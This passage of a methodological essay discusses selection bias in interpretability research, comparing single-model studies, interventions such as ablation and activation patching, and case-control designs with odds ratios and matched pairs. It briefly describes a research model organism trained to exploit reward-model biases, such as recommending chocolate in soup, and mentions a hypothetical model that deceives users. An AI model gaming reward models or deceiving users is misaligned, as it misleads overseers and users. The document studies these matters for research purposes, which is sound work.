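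Real features vary in strength and may be related before anyone selects on the behaviour. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023) extend the result to such cases in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*. They write the logarithm of the probability of selection as a sum of separate terms for the two variables and an interaction term, δ, multiplied by both. When δ is zero, the probability is a product of one factor for each variable. If a straight line with normally distributed errors describes how one variable depends on the other, selection changes the line's slope by δ times the variance of the errors, so the slope stays the same when δ is zero. But if the two variables are already related, the ratio between two probabilities, such as how many times more likely A is with C than without it, can change even when δ is zero.

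### From hospital patients to causal graphs

Epidemiologists often call this distortion Berkson's bias, after Berkson's *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). His example concerned diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. Each disease can send a person to hospital, so someone with both has two chances of being admitted. Hospital records can therefore show a relation between the diseases even if they are unrelated in the general population.

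The direction of that relation depends on what leads to admission. Berkson's calculations assumed that each disease contributes independently to the chance of admission. *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* (1986) argues that doctors may instead respond to the combination itself, which could change admission rates substantially. If doctors are much more willing to admit patients who have both diseases, the diseases may appear positively correlated in hospital records.

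*Observations by a statistical watchdog*, a statistician's recollections, describes a published medical paper that made this error when it used autopsy data to claim that people with hardened arteries were less likely to have cancer. The statistician and the physician Willem van der Linden showed with a numerical example that differences in the risk of death could create this pattern even if the two diseases were unrelated among the living. The autopsy data therefore could not settle whether the diseases were related.

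Berkson's bias can be tiny when the causes are weak, and some epidemiologists doubt that it has affected many findings. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 10% of models with neither A nor C, 11% of those with one and 12% of those with both. Among models that show the behaviour, A would then be present in 21.4% of those with C and 21.6% of those without, a difference too small to notice. But interpretability researchers look for features that have a large effect on the behaviour, and large effects can cause large distortions.

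Causal graphs, which represent each variable by a point and each direct effect by an arrow, show what these cases have in common. Hernán and colleagues use them to distinguish three reasons, apart from chance, why two variables may be associated. One may cause the other. The two may share a cause, as when smoking leads people both to carry matches and to develop lung cancer. Or they may share an effect, and the researchers have looked only at cases with a particular value of that effect. Hernán and colleagues propose reserving the term "selection bias" for this last situation and "confounding" for shared causes.

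*Endogenous Selection Bias* (Elwert and Winship, 2014) brought the graphical account to sociology. One of its examples, summarised in the online notes *Covariates*, assumes that talent and beauty are unrelated in the population but that either can make someone a successful Hollywood actor. A successful actor who lacks talent must then be beautiful, so the two qualities appear negatively related among successful actors.

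The graphs also show less obvious forms of selection. According to Hernán and colleagues, choosing cases by a consequence of a shared effect also creates an association between the causes of that effect. In their example, doctors prescribe a drug for heart disease, and independent causes of heart disease are associated among people who take it. Choosing models for their fame has the same effect if the behaviour made them famous. Matching models or filtering them for quality can also be selection on a collider.

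Selecting on the behaviour can also make two features look related when neither affects the behaviour. This can happen if one feature is a by-product of A and the other is a by-product of C.

A standard causal graph has an arrow from A to the behaviour and another from C, but does not show whether either feature suffices or both are needed. Readers can therefore tell from the graph that A and C may be associated among the chosen models, but not the direction of the association or when the product rule makes it disappear.

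### Why more data and closer study do not remove the bias

Training more models and again examining only those with the behaviour would not remove the distortion. Hernán and colleagues point out that associations due to chance shrink as a sample grows, while associations due to the causal structure do not. With a million models instead of 1,000, the correlation between A and C among the exhibiting models would still be −0.8, and the team would be more confident in it.

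Epidemiologists sometimes correct selection bias by giving extra weight to the kinds of cases that selection has made scarce. If one in four patients with certain characteristics remains in a study, each remaining patient counts as four. The last column of the table shows how this could work for models. Of the models with A alone, 5% show the behaviour, so each of the eight in the sample would count as 20, which restores the original 160. The same weight would restore the original 640 models with neither feature from the 32 in the sample.

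But to calculate these weights, the team must know that the rate is 5%, which it can't learn from exhibiting models alone. It also needs at least one exhibiting model of every kind. If either feature is enough to produce the behaviour, no exhibiting model lacks both, and no weight can recover the missing 640. Gkatzionis and colleagues add that researchers often calculate weights without allowing for interactions between the variables, although the interaction determines the size of the bias.

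Collier and Mahoney conclude that examining each chosen case more thoroughly does not remove selection bias. They are discussing political science, where scholars may trace the sequence of events within a single country. Such detailed work can reveal a great deal about the chosen cases, but they are still the cases in which unusual influences did much to produce the outcome.

They do see a benefit in this, because closely studying extreme cases is a good way to discover those unusual influences. In the nine-model example, the model with a feature strength of 0 scored 20 entirely because of something else, and researchers who studied that model carefully might find out what it was. But they would be wrong to assume that the same influence accounts for most of the behaviour in models generally.

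## The case for studying one exhibiting model closely

Researchers who study a single exhibiting model can accept the critics' statistics but deny that they apply, because selection bias distorts conclusions about a set of models and many single-model studies draw no such conclusion. In political science, Seawright and Gerring (2008) say in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* that most case studies use one case to learn about a larger population, so the choice of case matters a great deal. But they also recognise studies that try to explain one particular case for its own sake. These have little or no selection problem, because the researchers knew which case they cared about before they began. A model that millions of people use can be such a case.

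### What one example can prove

Studying one model can also settle whether something happens at all. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, writes rhyming couplets. Since Haiku produces text one token at a time, it might improvise, starting a line without a planned rhyme and choosing a rhyming word only at the end. Or it might settle on candidate rhymes first and write the line to fit. The researchers initially expected improvisation.

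Researchers gave a language model a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method they used to trace how the model did this. Researchers train a replacement model, in which features that are easier to interpret stand in for some of the original model's neurons. They then graph how the features influenced one another on a given prompt. In the graph for this couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

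A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the team intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed its preference for "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They also suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green" at various points in the text, but this changed the probability of the final word only when done at the line break.

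Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs". One planned rhyme is enough to refute the claim that language models always improvise their rhymes, however other models write poetry. The example supports the existence claim and, for this couplet, the production claim. It does not show how often models plan their rhymes, or whether planning distinguishes models that write good poetry from those that write bad poetry.

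### Creating the missing contrast

Defenders of studying only models that exhibit a behaviour argue that an intervention creates the comparison critics say is missing. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner apply to AI an account of causation in which X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else in the system stays fixed. Political scientists who have only cases of revolution often ask what would have happened without some suspected cause, and Collier and Mahoney accept such reasoning as a way to compensate for the lack of real contrasting cases. With a neural network, researchers can alter the suspected cause and run the model instead of having to imagine the outcome, as a historian must.

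The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers switch off part of a trained model and measure what it can no longer do. Suppose an exhibiting model answers 90 of 100 prompts correctly. The researchers set the output of head F to zero and rerun the prompts, and the model now answers 25 correctly. The altered model can serve as the missing non-exhibiting model. In one respect it is a better match than any sibling trained from a different seed, because the sibling would differ from the original in nearly every parameter, while the altered model differs only in the change to F.

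F may never output zero in normal use, so the drop could partly reflect the unfamiliar signal. Researchers can instead substitute F's average output over many inputs, its output on some other input, or its usual output with random noise added. Mueller and colleagues warn that these operations differ and will lead researchers to identify different components as important.

Activation patching uses the output from another input. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with two prompts about capital cities:

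1. Run the model on "The capital of France is", to which it answers "Paris", and save its internal activations.
2. Run the same model on "The capital of Germany is", to which it answers "Berlin".
3. Run the Germany prompt again, but replace the activation of one component with the one saved from the France prompt.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved towards "Paris", then repeat the third step for other components.

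If patching one component makes "Paris" much more likely, that component carries information the model uses to choose the answer. Mueller and colleagues express the result as an indirect effect. Let m be the measurement, such as the probability of "Paris", let x be the prompt, and let v be the normal value of the component V. If v′ is the substituted value, the size of the effect is the difference

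m(do(V = v′) | x) − m(V = v | x)

where "do" means that the researcher has forced the value instead of waiting for it to occur. If the probability of "Paris" on the Germany prompt rises from 0.01 to 0.61, the effect is 0.60.

Patching works because a model chosen for showing a behaviour still gives different outputs to different prompts. It answers "Paris" to one prompt and "Berlin" to another, with the same parameters in both runs. Researchers can use the difference between the runs to find which components matter, without a second model.

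A well-designed substitution can also rule out the possibility that an intervention merely damaged the model. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". When they suppressed features for Dallas, features for Texas weakened, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed features that promote naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". General damage might well have stopped the model from answering "Austin", but it would be unlikely to make the model name the correct capital of a different state.

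Researchers can be more selective still by removing or reversing one kind of information. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment that tested whether BERT, an older language model, uses the boundaries of relative clauses to decide if a verb should be singular or plural. The researchers edited the model's internal representation of a verb to indicate wrongly that it was inside or outside such a clause, and left other information unchanged. If the model uses the boundaries as a grammarian would expect, one edit should increase its errors and the other should reduce them. An edit that merely disrupted the model would not be expected to reduce errors.

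Finding that an ablation has no effect is harder to interpret. Researchers can ablate many attention heads in trained language models with little visible loss, perhaps because other heads do the same work. A single neuron, by contrast, often helps represent several unrelated things, so ablating it can impair abilities that have little in common.

Even a clear effect can give the wrong impression of how much a feature contributes. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model organism that had learned in training to give answers that fit the known biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases favoured chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. In their attribution graph, this recommendation came mostly from features for recipes in general, and only weakly from features for the biases. Yet suppressing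 the bias features was enough to change the answer to vegetables. An experiment that recorded only this change would have exaggerated how much the bias features contributed.

Researchers can test whether changing a feature changes a model's behaviour without needing a second model that lacks the behaviour. These interventions are the best evidence that defenders of single-model studies have for claiming that the feature produces the behaviour. Interventions and comparisons between models sometimes lead to different conclusions about whether the same feature also explains why other models behave differently.

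### Rare behaviours in expensive models

Sometimes researchers have few or no other models to compare with the one that shows the behaviour, because a developer that has paid for one very large training run seldom repeats it with other seeds. Rare behaviours are also hard to reproduce. If a behaviour appears in only 1% of runs, researchers would have to train 299 models for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

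Choosing a few models at random would not help much. Seawright and Gerring simulated random samples from a population whose true average was 0.5. The sample averages had a standard deviation of about 0.009 with 1,000 cases per sample and about 0.128 with five. Small random samples are right on average, but any one may be far off. They therefore recommend that researchers who can study only a few cases choose them deliberately. If 1% of models show a behaviour, five models chosen at random would include no example of it 95% of the time.

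One method they describe is to choose an extreme case, whose value on some variable lies far from the average. They use democracy scores from 1995 as an example, on a scale from −10 to +10. The mean score was 2.76, with a standard deviation of 6.92. Qatar and Saudi Arabia scored −10, which put them furthest from the mean, at 1.84 standard deviations, so they would be natural places to look for causes of autocracy. Such a case is useful because its value is rare, whether high or low. By the same reasoning, an interpretability researcher would study the one model in a hundred that deceives its users.

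Seawright and Gerring attach two conditions to this method. It is purely exploratory, so once researchers have a specific hypothesis they should switch to a method that can test it. They should also keep comparing the case with the rest of the population, because a case is extreme only relative to the others. In the example of 200 models, the 180 that failed the behavioural test provide that comparison while researchers search for a hypothesis. Once the search produces F, researchers also need to know how often those 180 have F.

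Exploration also has to come first because nobody can search 200 models for F before working out what F is. Collier and Mahoney make this point about countries. They say that when little is known about an outcome, close study of one or two examples may be more productive than a broad comparison by researchers who don't know the subject well enough to choose sound concepts and measurements.

Researchers define induction heads, one of the best-known findings in the field, by what they do, so others can look for them in any transformer. When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it there and makes that token more likely to come next. If a text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later repeats "the cat", the head promotes "sat".

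### Testing whether a feature is necessary

Some methodologists reject all designs in which every case has the same outcome. The political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba wrote in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994) that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about the causes of an outcome from such a study, although they later allowed that it could suggest hypotheses. Collier and Mahoney think this rejection is too sweeping. They point out that the distortion that concerns econometricians affects estimates of how causes and outcomes vary together, which a study without variation in the outcome does not make. Such a study can still use John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, which compares cases with the same outcome and eliminates any factor that some of them lack.

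Elimination works well against claims of necessity. Only a model that shows the behaviour without F can refute the claim that F is necessary, so exhibiting models are the right ones to search. Seawright and Gerring, citing Dion (1998), note that a single exception refutes a deterministic claim, provided it belongs to the population the claim covers. The team should also check that F is really absent, because a search that misses an unusual version of it would produce a false exception.

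In the running example, two exhibiting models lack F. Suppose instead that all 20 had it. That would not prove necessity, but it would limit how common exceptions could be. If a share q of all exhibiting models lacked F, the probability of finding it in 20 chosen at random would be (1 − q)²⁰. This falls to 5% when q is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. The team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most 14% of exhibiting models lack F. The limit depends on how many models it examines:

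| Exhibiting models examined, all with F | Upper limit on the share that lack F |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These limits assume that the team chose the exhibiting models without regard to F. The calculation does not apply if the team examined only those in which F seemed likely to appear.

Critics reasonably reply that a necessary condition may be trivial, as having attention heads is for a transformer. Suppose F has nothing to do with the behaviour. If 99% of all models from the recipe have F, there is an 82% chance that 20 exhibiting models will all have it. If half of all models have F, the chance is about one in a million. Finding F in all 20 could therefore be almost worthless or very strong evidence of a connection, depending on how common F is, and researchers need to check non-exhibiting models to find that out.

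Intervention does not remove this difficulty. Lindsey and colleagues found many features on addition prompts that represented only that the prompt involved numbers, or that made the answer more likely to be a number. They call the circuits containing these features "boring". The features are essential to the model's function, but they don't explain how it arrives at one number rather than another. The researchers could recognise them as boring because they already knew what the other sums had in common.

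### Single patients and influential books

In neuropsychology, Caramazza (1986) argued in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* that only single-patient studies allow valid inferences from brain damage to the healthy mind. The argument assumes that damage can impair one part of the mind and leave others intact, that all healthy people have roughly the same mental organisation, and that damage does not create substantially new functions. If so, each patient has the common organisation with something missing, and careful study of one patient can be informative about everyone.

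Group averages are riskier, because patients with similar symptoms may have different damage. The same can be true of models. Suppose ten exhibiting models depend entirely on F and ten others produce the behaviour by another route. Ablating F would eliminate the behaviour in the first ten and leave the others unaffected. The behaviour would fall by half on average, but not in any individual model. Researchers who studied the models one at a time would not mistake that average for the effect in each model.

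Interpretability researchers can also meet some of these assumptions more easily than neuropsychologists can, because they choose the damage, can undo it, and study a model that does not relearn anything in between. But for models, the assumption that everyone has the same mental organisation becomes the assumption that training gives them the same mechanisms. Researchers cannot test this sharing claim by studying one model. Caramazza's argument shows how to learn about a population from one case if its members are alike in the relevant way, but critics of single-model studies doubt that models are.

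One defence from political science is based on results. Rogowski (1995), in *The Role of Theory and Anomaly in Social-Scientific Inference*, praised King, Keohane and Verba's book for trying to bridge the gap between qualitative and quantitative research. But, as Collier and Mahoney report, he suggested that some of the most influential studies in comparative politics had produced valuable findings while breaking the rules of case selection. The two sides disagreed about books such as Robert Bates's study of agricultural policy in tropical Africa and Peter Katzenstein's study of small European states. They differed partly on what those books were trying to explain, and therefore on whether their cases lacked variation.

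Rogowski's examples are themselves chosen for their success. Without knowing how many studies of the same design led nowhere, we can't conclude from them that the design is usually reliable. But they do show that it can produce valuable work, which is enough to refute the claim that nothing can be learned from it.

### Whether closer study escapes the bias

Defenders might hope that studying a model in enough detail makes up for a biased choice. Political scientists call this kind of detailed work within-case analysis. A researcher explaining one revolution can check a hypothesis against the sequence of events, the motives of officials, and the behaviour of different regions. Case studies often have more possible explanations than observations, and the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that within-case analysis solves this problem by drawing many observations from one case.

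Collier and Mahoney accept that benefit, though not as a cure for selection bias. Their objection needs care when applied to neural networks, because an intervention can correctly measure what a feature contributes in the chosen model, regardless of why researchers chose it. The error comes when they assume that other models are similar.

For example, in the nine models from the previous section, a feature contributes 0, 10 or 20 points to the behaviour score. Ablating the feature lowers the score by an average of 10 points across all nine models, but by 13.3 across the six that score at least 20. Each of those six measurements is correct, but their average overstates the feature's average contribution across all nine models by a third. The flattened slope among the same six models understates it.

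Collier and Mahoney call it "complexification based on extreme cases" when researchers mistakenly treat the unusual influences behind extreme cases as the explanation for cases in general. This mistake exaggerates newly discovered causes, while truncation tends to make the main causes look weaker than they are.

Michael Porter's study of industrial competitiveness compared successful and unsuccessful industries, but only in ten trading nations that were already competitive or rapidly becoming so. Porter concluded that each nation's problems and solutions were unique. Collier and Mahoney suspect that his choice of nations encouraged this conclusion, because it is harder to detect what makes a whole economy competitive without uncompetitive economies in the sample. An interpretability team that examines only highly capable models could likewise find many peculiar circuits and overlook what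 made them all capable.

The complexity may also be real, if causes work differently in extreme cases. Collier and Mahoney regard choosing between these two interpretations as an unresolved problem for qualitative research. Interpretability researchers can make some progress by applying the same intervention to less extreme models, but then they would no longer be studying only models that show the behaviour.

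### How one laboratory reported its choices

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present successes from that quarter. They call these examples "undoubtedly a biased sample" and say the limitations of their tools shaped it. Anthropic's public summary describes the tasks as "representative of ten crucial model behaviors". This may mean only that each task is an example of some behaviour, but readers could easily conclude that the examples are typical.

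Which examples were published depends on whether the method worked. If the tools trace simple mechanisms more easily than complicated ones, the published examples would make Haiku's workings look simpler than they are, even if every explanation were correct. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it investigated. In the other half, the model may not plan, or the replacement model may have failed to capture the relevant features, so the figure doesn't estimate how often Haiku plans its rhymes.

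As a precaution, the team labelled and grouped features before measuring the effects of interventions, and tried to choose their case studies before running the validation experiments. They also point out that their way of intervening guarantees some agreement with the graph, because it holds activations in the earlier layers at values they have set, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

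In one part of the study, Lindsey and colleagues compared Haiku with a smaller, less capable model. They found that language-independent features were more prevalent in Haiku, and they suggest that such features are linked to capability. Finding this difference required a second model, but with only two models, the difference could also come from anything else that distinguishes them, such as their training data.

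The laboratory is cautious about using these methods to check whether a model is safe. A successful case can reveal a real problem, but the researchers say there is a very significant chance that their present methods would miss computations that matter for safety. If they looked for a dangerous mechanism and found none, they would treat that as only modest evidence that the model was safe.

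## The case for adding models that lack the behaviour

Epidemiologists who study a rare cancer face much the same problem as a team whose models seldom show a behaviour. Almost none of the people in a random sample would develop the cancer within a few years, so epidemiologists start with patients, called cases. They also sample people without the disease, called controls, and compare how many in each group had a given exposure, such as smoking. Interpretability researchers can use the same design, known as a case-control study, with exhibiting models as cases, non-exhibiting models as controls and F as the exposure. Like the studies of economic growth that Geddes criticised, a case-control study selects on the outcome, but it can measure how strongly the exposure and the outcome go together.

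### Why the odds ratio survives selection

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9. Let a and b be the numbers of exhibiting models with and without F, and let c and d be the numbers of non-exhibiting models with and without F. The odds of having F are a/b among exhibiting models and c/d among the others. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio:

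(a/b) / (c/d) = ad / bc

Researchers who want to explain the behaviour are asking the reverse question, how the odds of the behaviour depend on F. Those odds are a/c among models with F and b/d among models without it, and their ratio is

(a/c) / (b/d) = ad / bc

The two ratios are equal. Now suppose the team examines only a share s of the exhibiting models and a share t of the non-exhibiting ones, and chooses them without regard to F. The expected numbers in the four groups become sa, sb, tc and td, and the odds ratio in the sample is

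(sa × td) / (sb × tc) = ad / bc

The fraction of models included from each group cancels out of the odds ratio, so the team can include every model that shows the behaviour and only a few that don't without changing the ratio it should expect.

In the rare-F world, suppose the team can examine only 40 of the 200 models. It takes all 20 models that show the behaviour and draws 20 of the other 180 at random. Since 18 of those 180 have F, the team can expect to find F in 2 of the 20 it draws.

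| | All 200 models | 20 exhibiting and 20 others |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibiting, with F | 18 | 18 |
| Exhibiting, without F | 2 | 2 |
| Non-exhibiting, with F | 18 | 2 |
| Non-exhibiting, without F | 162 | 18 |
| Odds ratio | 81 | 81 |
| Models with F that show the behaviour | 50% | 90% |
| Models without F that show the behaviour | 1.2% | 10% |

The odds ratio is right, but the percentages are wrong because the behaviour is five times as common in the team's sample as in the population. In the common-F world, the same procedure would find F in about 18 of the 20 non-exhibiting models, giving an odds ratio of 1. The team could not tell the two worlds apart using only the exhibiting models, but adding 20 non-exhibiting models is enough to do so.

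The proof requires that a model's chance of entering the sample does not depend on F once we know whether it shows the behaviour. In their textbook *The Analysis of Case-Control Studies*, Breslow and Day (1980) show how much a violation can bias the result. They imagine 10,000 people, 30% of whom have an exposure that doubles the rate of a disease. A study that includes every patient and 10% of the healthy people finds an odds ratio of about 2. If it instead includes 10% of the healthy people with the exposure but only 5% of those without, the odds ratio falls to 1.02, and the exposure appears harmless. An interpretability team would make the same mistake if it dropped the non-exhibiting models it could not make sense of, and these included half of those without F.

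*Jerome Cornfield's Contributions to Epidemiology* recounts how the statistician introduced the odds ratio from case-control studies as an estimate of relative risk. He showed in 1951 that the two are close when the disease is rare. In Breslow and Day's example, an exposure that exactly doubles the yearly rate of disease gives an odds ratio of 2.03 over three years. The approximation fails when the outcome is common. In the rare-F world, half the models with F show the behaviour, so the odds ratio of 81 is about twice the ratio of the probabilities, which is 41.

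Researchers can extend the method to several features at once with logistic regression, which writes the logarithm of the odds as a sum:

log(odds of the behaviour) = α + β₁ × (feature 1) + β₂ × (feature 2) + …

Each β is the logarithm of an odds ratio. Sampling by outcome adds log(s/t) to α but does not change any β. In the example, s is 1 and t is 1/9, so the odds of the behaviour are nine times too high whether or not a model has F. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, proved that analysts can fit this model as if they had chosen their subjects before anyone fell ill. In large samples, both the odds ratios and their standard errors are correct.

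However, adding controls does not by itself remove the bias in the estimated association between two features. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, A and C were independent and either was enough to produce the behaviour. If a team examines all 360 exhibiting models and 360 of the 640 others, it will find 40 models with both features, 160 with only A, 160 with only C and 360 with neither. The odds ratio between A and C is then (40 × 360) / (160 × 160), or 0.56, when the true value is 1. The team can correct this by counting each non-exhibiting model as 640/360 models, which it could not do if its sample contained only exhibiting models.

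### Which claims a case-control study supports

A case-control study tests difference more directly than it tests the other four claims. Difference is the claim that F is why some models show the behaviour and others don't. An odds ratio near 1 is strong evidence against this claim. A high odds ratio is expected if the claim is true, but it could also occur if F only accompanies the real cause.

A strong association does limit what that real cause could be. Breslow and Day quote a result that Cornfield and colleagues published in 1959, during the debate over smoking and lung cancer. Some sceptics suggested that a gene might make people both smoke and develop cancer. To explain why smokers had about nine times the risk, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and raise the risk at least ninefold itself. In the rare-F world the corresponding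 figure is 41, so if F has no effect and a hidden factor H explains the whole association, H must be at least 41 times as common among models with F as among models without it. Even if all 36 models with F had H, at most 4 of the 164 models without F could have it.

Cornfield's condition rules out loosely related alternatives, but features inside a network can be very closely related. An induction head, for example, depends on a head that attends to the previous token. If F is the previous-token head, the induction head could easily satisfy the condition.

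A case-control study can't show how often the behaviour occurs, or how often models with F exhibit it, because the researchers decided how many exhibiting models to include. In a sample of 20 exhibiting and 20 non-exhibiting models, half would show the behaviour whether the true rate was 10% or one in a million. But interpretability researchers often know how common the behaviour is among their candidate models, since testing what a model does usually takes much less work than studying its internals. The team in the example tested all 200 models before examining 40, so it knows that each sampled non-exhibiting model stands for nine. Its 2 non-exhibiting models with F therefore represent 18, which means 18 of 36 models with F exhibit the behaviour, the correct rate of 50%.

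Adding models that lack the behaviour does not help show that F occurs in a model with the behaviour, since one example is enough. It adds little to an estimate of how many models with the behaviour have F, because that estimate comes from the models with the behaviour. It also does not test whether F helps produce the behaviour. If F were equally common in models with and without the behaviour, the odds ratio would be 1 even if F were an indispensable part of the mechanism, because something else would determine which models use F.

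### Comparing matched pairs

If the models that show the behaviour come from several training recipes, a random sample of models that lack it may also differ from them in architecture or data. Epidemiologists often address this problem by pairing each case with a similar control. A team can likewise pair each model that shows the behaviour with one from the same recipe that lacks it.

Some pairs then reveal nothing about the odds ratio. If both models have F, or neither does, F cannot be what separates them. The evidence comes from the discordant pairs, in which only one model has F. Let p₁ be the probability that the exhibiting model in a pair has F, and p₀ the probability that its partner has F. The probability that only the exhibiting model has it is p₁(1 − p₀), and the probability that only the partner has it is (1 − p₁)p₀. Dividing gives

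p₁(1 − p₀) / [(1 − p₁)p₀] = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)]

which is the odds ratio. The team can therefore estimate the odds ratio by counting the discordant pairs of each kind and dividing one count by the other. F may be common under one recipe and rare under another, as long as the odds ratio is the same for both.

Breslow and Day illustrate the method with a study of women in a retirement community near Los Angeles, 63 of whom developed cancer of the lining of the womb. Researchers matched each patient to women of about the same age and marital status who had moved there at about the same time. Using one control per patient, they found 29 pairs in which only the patient had taken oestrogen and 3 in which only the control had. The estimated odds ratio is 29/3, or 9.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 49.6.

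If oestrogen had no connection with the disease, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, so a split as uneven as 29 to 3 would be very improbable. The same reasoning shows why a handful of model pairs is too few. A team might find that the exhibiting model has F in all five of its discordant pairs, but if F had no connection with the behaviour, all five would still go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%.

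Matching creates a bias of its own if analysts ignore it afterwards. Pearce gives an example in *Analysis of matched case-control studies* (2016). Suppose researchers want to know whether poverty increases the risk of death, and compare each person who died with a living sibling. Poverty runs in families, so most of the people who died will have siblings about as rich or poor as they were. The two groups will contain similar numbers of poor people, and poverty will seem to have little effect. Pairing models by recipe causes the same problem when the recipe influences F, because a model that shows the behaviour and has F will usually be paired with one that also has F.

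A hypothetical study in the same paper shows the size of the error. It has 390 cases, each paired with a control of similar age. The exposure occurs in 180 cases and 132 controls, so an analyst who ignores the pairs gets an odds ratio of 1.68. The true value is 2.00, the ratio of the 96 pairs in which only the case has the exposure to the 48 in which only the control has it. The reporting guidelines *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* confirm that ignoring individual matching usually pulls the odds ratio towards 1. A team that overlooked the matching in its study would therefore tend to miss real differences between its models.

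Analysts who remember the matching can still get the wrong odds ratio if they fit an ordinary logistic regression with a separate intercept α for each pair to account for everything the two models have in common. Breslow and Day show that this gives the square of the correct odds ratio, so Pearce's 2.00 would become 4 and the oestrogen study's 9.67 would become 93. Conditional logistic regression avoids the error by taking as given that each pair contains exactly one case.

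Some matched studies can be analysed without keeping the pairs. Pearce points out that if the matching used broad categories such as age groups, analysts can pool everyone in a category, calculate an odds ratio for each category and combine the results. In his example, this gives the same estimate as the paired analysis, with a slightly narrower confidence interval. Pairs are necessary when the matching is individual, as with siblings. By this reasoning, a team with 50 runs from each of four recipes could analyse the runs as four groups. A team would need to keep the pairs if it matched each model that shows the behaviour to the one run that branched off from it late in training.

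### How many models are enough

A small comparison can produce a convincing difference by chance if researchers search through enough features. Suppose a team has 144 candidates, the number of attention heads in GPT-2 small, and defines each by what it does so that the team can look for it in any sibling model. Suppose also that none is related to the behaviour, and that each is present by chance in half of all models. The team compares three models that show the behaviour with three that don't, looking for a candidate present in all of the first group and none of the second. Each candidate has a (1/2)⁶, or 1/64, chance of fitting this pattern, so the team can expect 144/64, or about two, to separate the groups perfectly.

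| Models compared | Useless candidates expected to separate them perfectly | Expected if one model may be an exception |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 2.25 | 15.75 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 7 and 7 | 0.009 | 0.13 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |

Comparing five models that show the behaviour with five that lack it seems reasonably safe if the team allows no exceptions, but it probably would allow one if it found a feature that fitted nine of the ten models. The expected number of chance matches also grows in proportion to the number of candidate features. A team that searched a million learned features, each present in half of all models, would expect nearly 1,000 of them to separate the two groups perfectly by chance. Rare or nearly universal features produce fewer chance matches, because perfect separation is most likely when a feature occurs in half of all models.

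Testing on held-out models helps to rule out false candidates. The team chooses its candidate using some of the models, fixes the definition of F and the threshold for counting it as present, and only then examines models that played no part in the choice. A candidate unrelated to the behaviour has a 1 in 64 chance of separating three new exhibiting models from three new non-exhibiting ones. This test reduces the expected number of false candidates from roughly two after the first search to about 0.04.

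Searching all 12 models at once would give the same figure, since 144/2¹² is also about 0.04. But holding models out lets researchers do the calculation without knowing how many candidates there were. That helps because researchers often adjust a definition several times before it fits, and each version is another candidate that nobody counts. Biderman and colleagues warn of a similar problem with inputs. Single neurons in BERT have seemed to represent simple concepts partly because researchers inspected them on a narrow set of texts, so an interpretation should also predict the model's behaviour on other kinds of text.

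Once the team has a fixed candidate, it has to decide how many non-exhibiting models to examine for each exhibiting one. According to Breslow and Day, when the association is weak, a study with M controls per case has M/(M + 1) of the efficiency it would have with complete information about the control population. One control per case gives 50% efficiency and four give 80%. Going beyond five or ten adds little unless the association is extreme. In the rare-F world, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 10 to 640 with 20 non-exhibiting models, from 16 to 415 with 80, and from 17 to 380 with all 180. The intervals stay wide even with more controls because only two exhibiting models lack F.

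### Sampling models before testing them

A more ambitious proposal is to sample models without regard to their behaviour and study all of them. Li and colleagues came close to this when they trained 270 small transformers before finding out which rule each one followed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) formalises the idea. An architecture and a training procedure define a probability distribution over the parameters a run could end with. Each run is a draw from that distribution, so a finding about one model is a finding about one draw.

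Unlike a case-control study, such a sample shows how common the behaviour is, how common F is, and how often they occur together. It also avoids the distortion in relations among features that comes from choosing models for the behaviour. The same models can be used to study behaviours that nobody had thought of when training began, whereas the controls for one behaviour may be a poor sample for studying another.

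A random sample, however, contains few examples of anything rare. If the team in the rare-F world examined 40 of its 200 models at random, it could expect only 4 to show the behaviour. It would have a 64% chance of missing both exhibiting models that lack F, in which case it would wrongly conclude that the behaviour never occurs without F. For the same number of internal examinations, the case-control sample is much more informative about F. A team can get most of the benefits of both designs by sampling its runs without regard to behaviour, testing all of them, and then examining the internals of every exhibiting model and some of the others.

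Biderman and colleagues give the broadest argument for studying populations of models. They complain that most circuit analysis examines a single model, often at a single checkpoint, whereas an account of the training process would apply to every model the process produces. They cite evidence from several checkpoints and model sizes which suggests that a high-level mechanism can remain consistent while the neurons involved change. If so, a claim about a specific neuron, such as neuron 347 in layer 8, would describe only one model.

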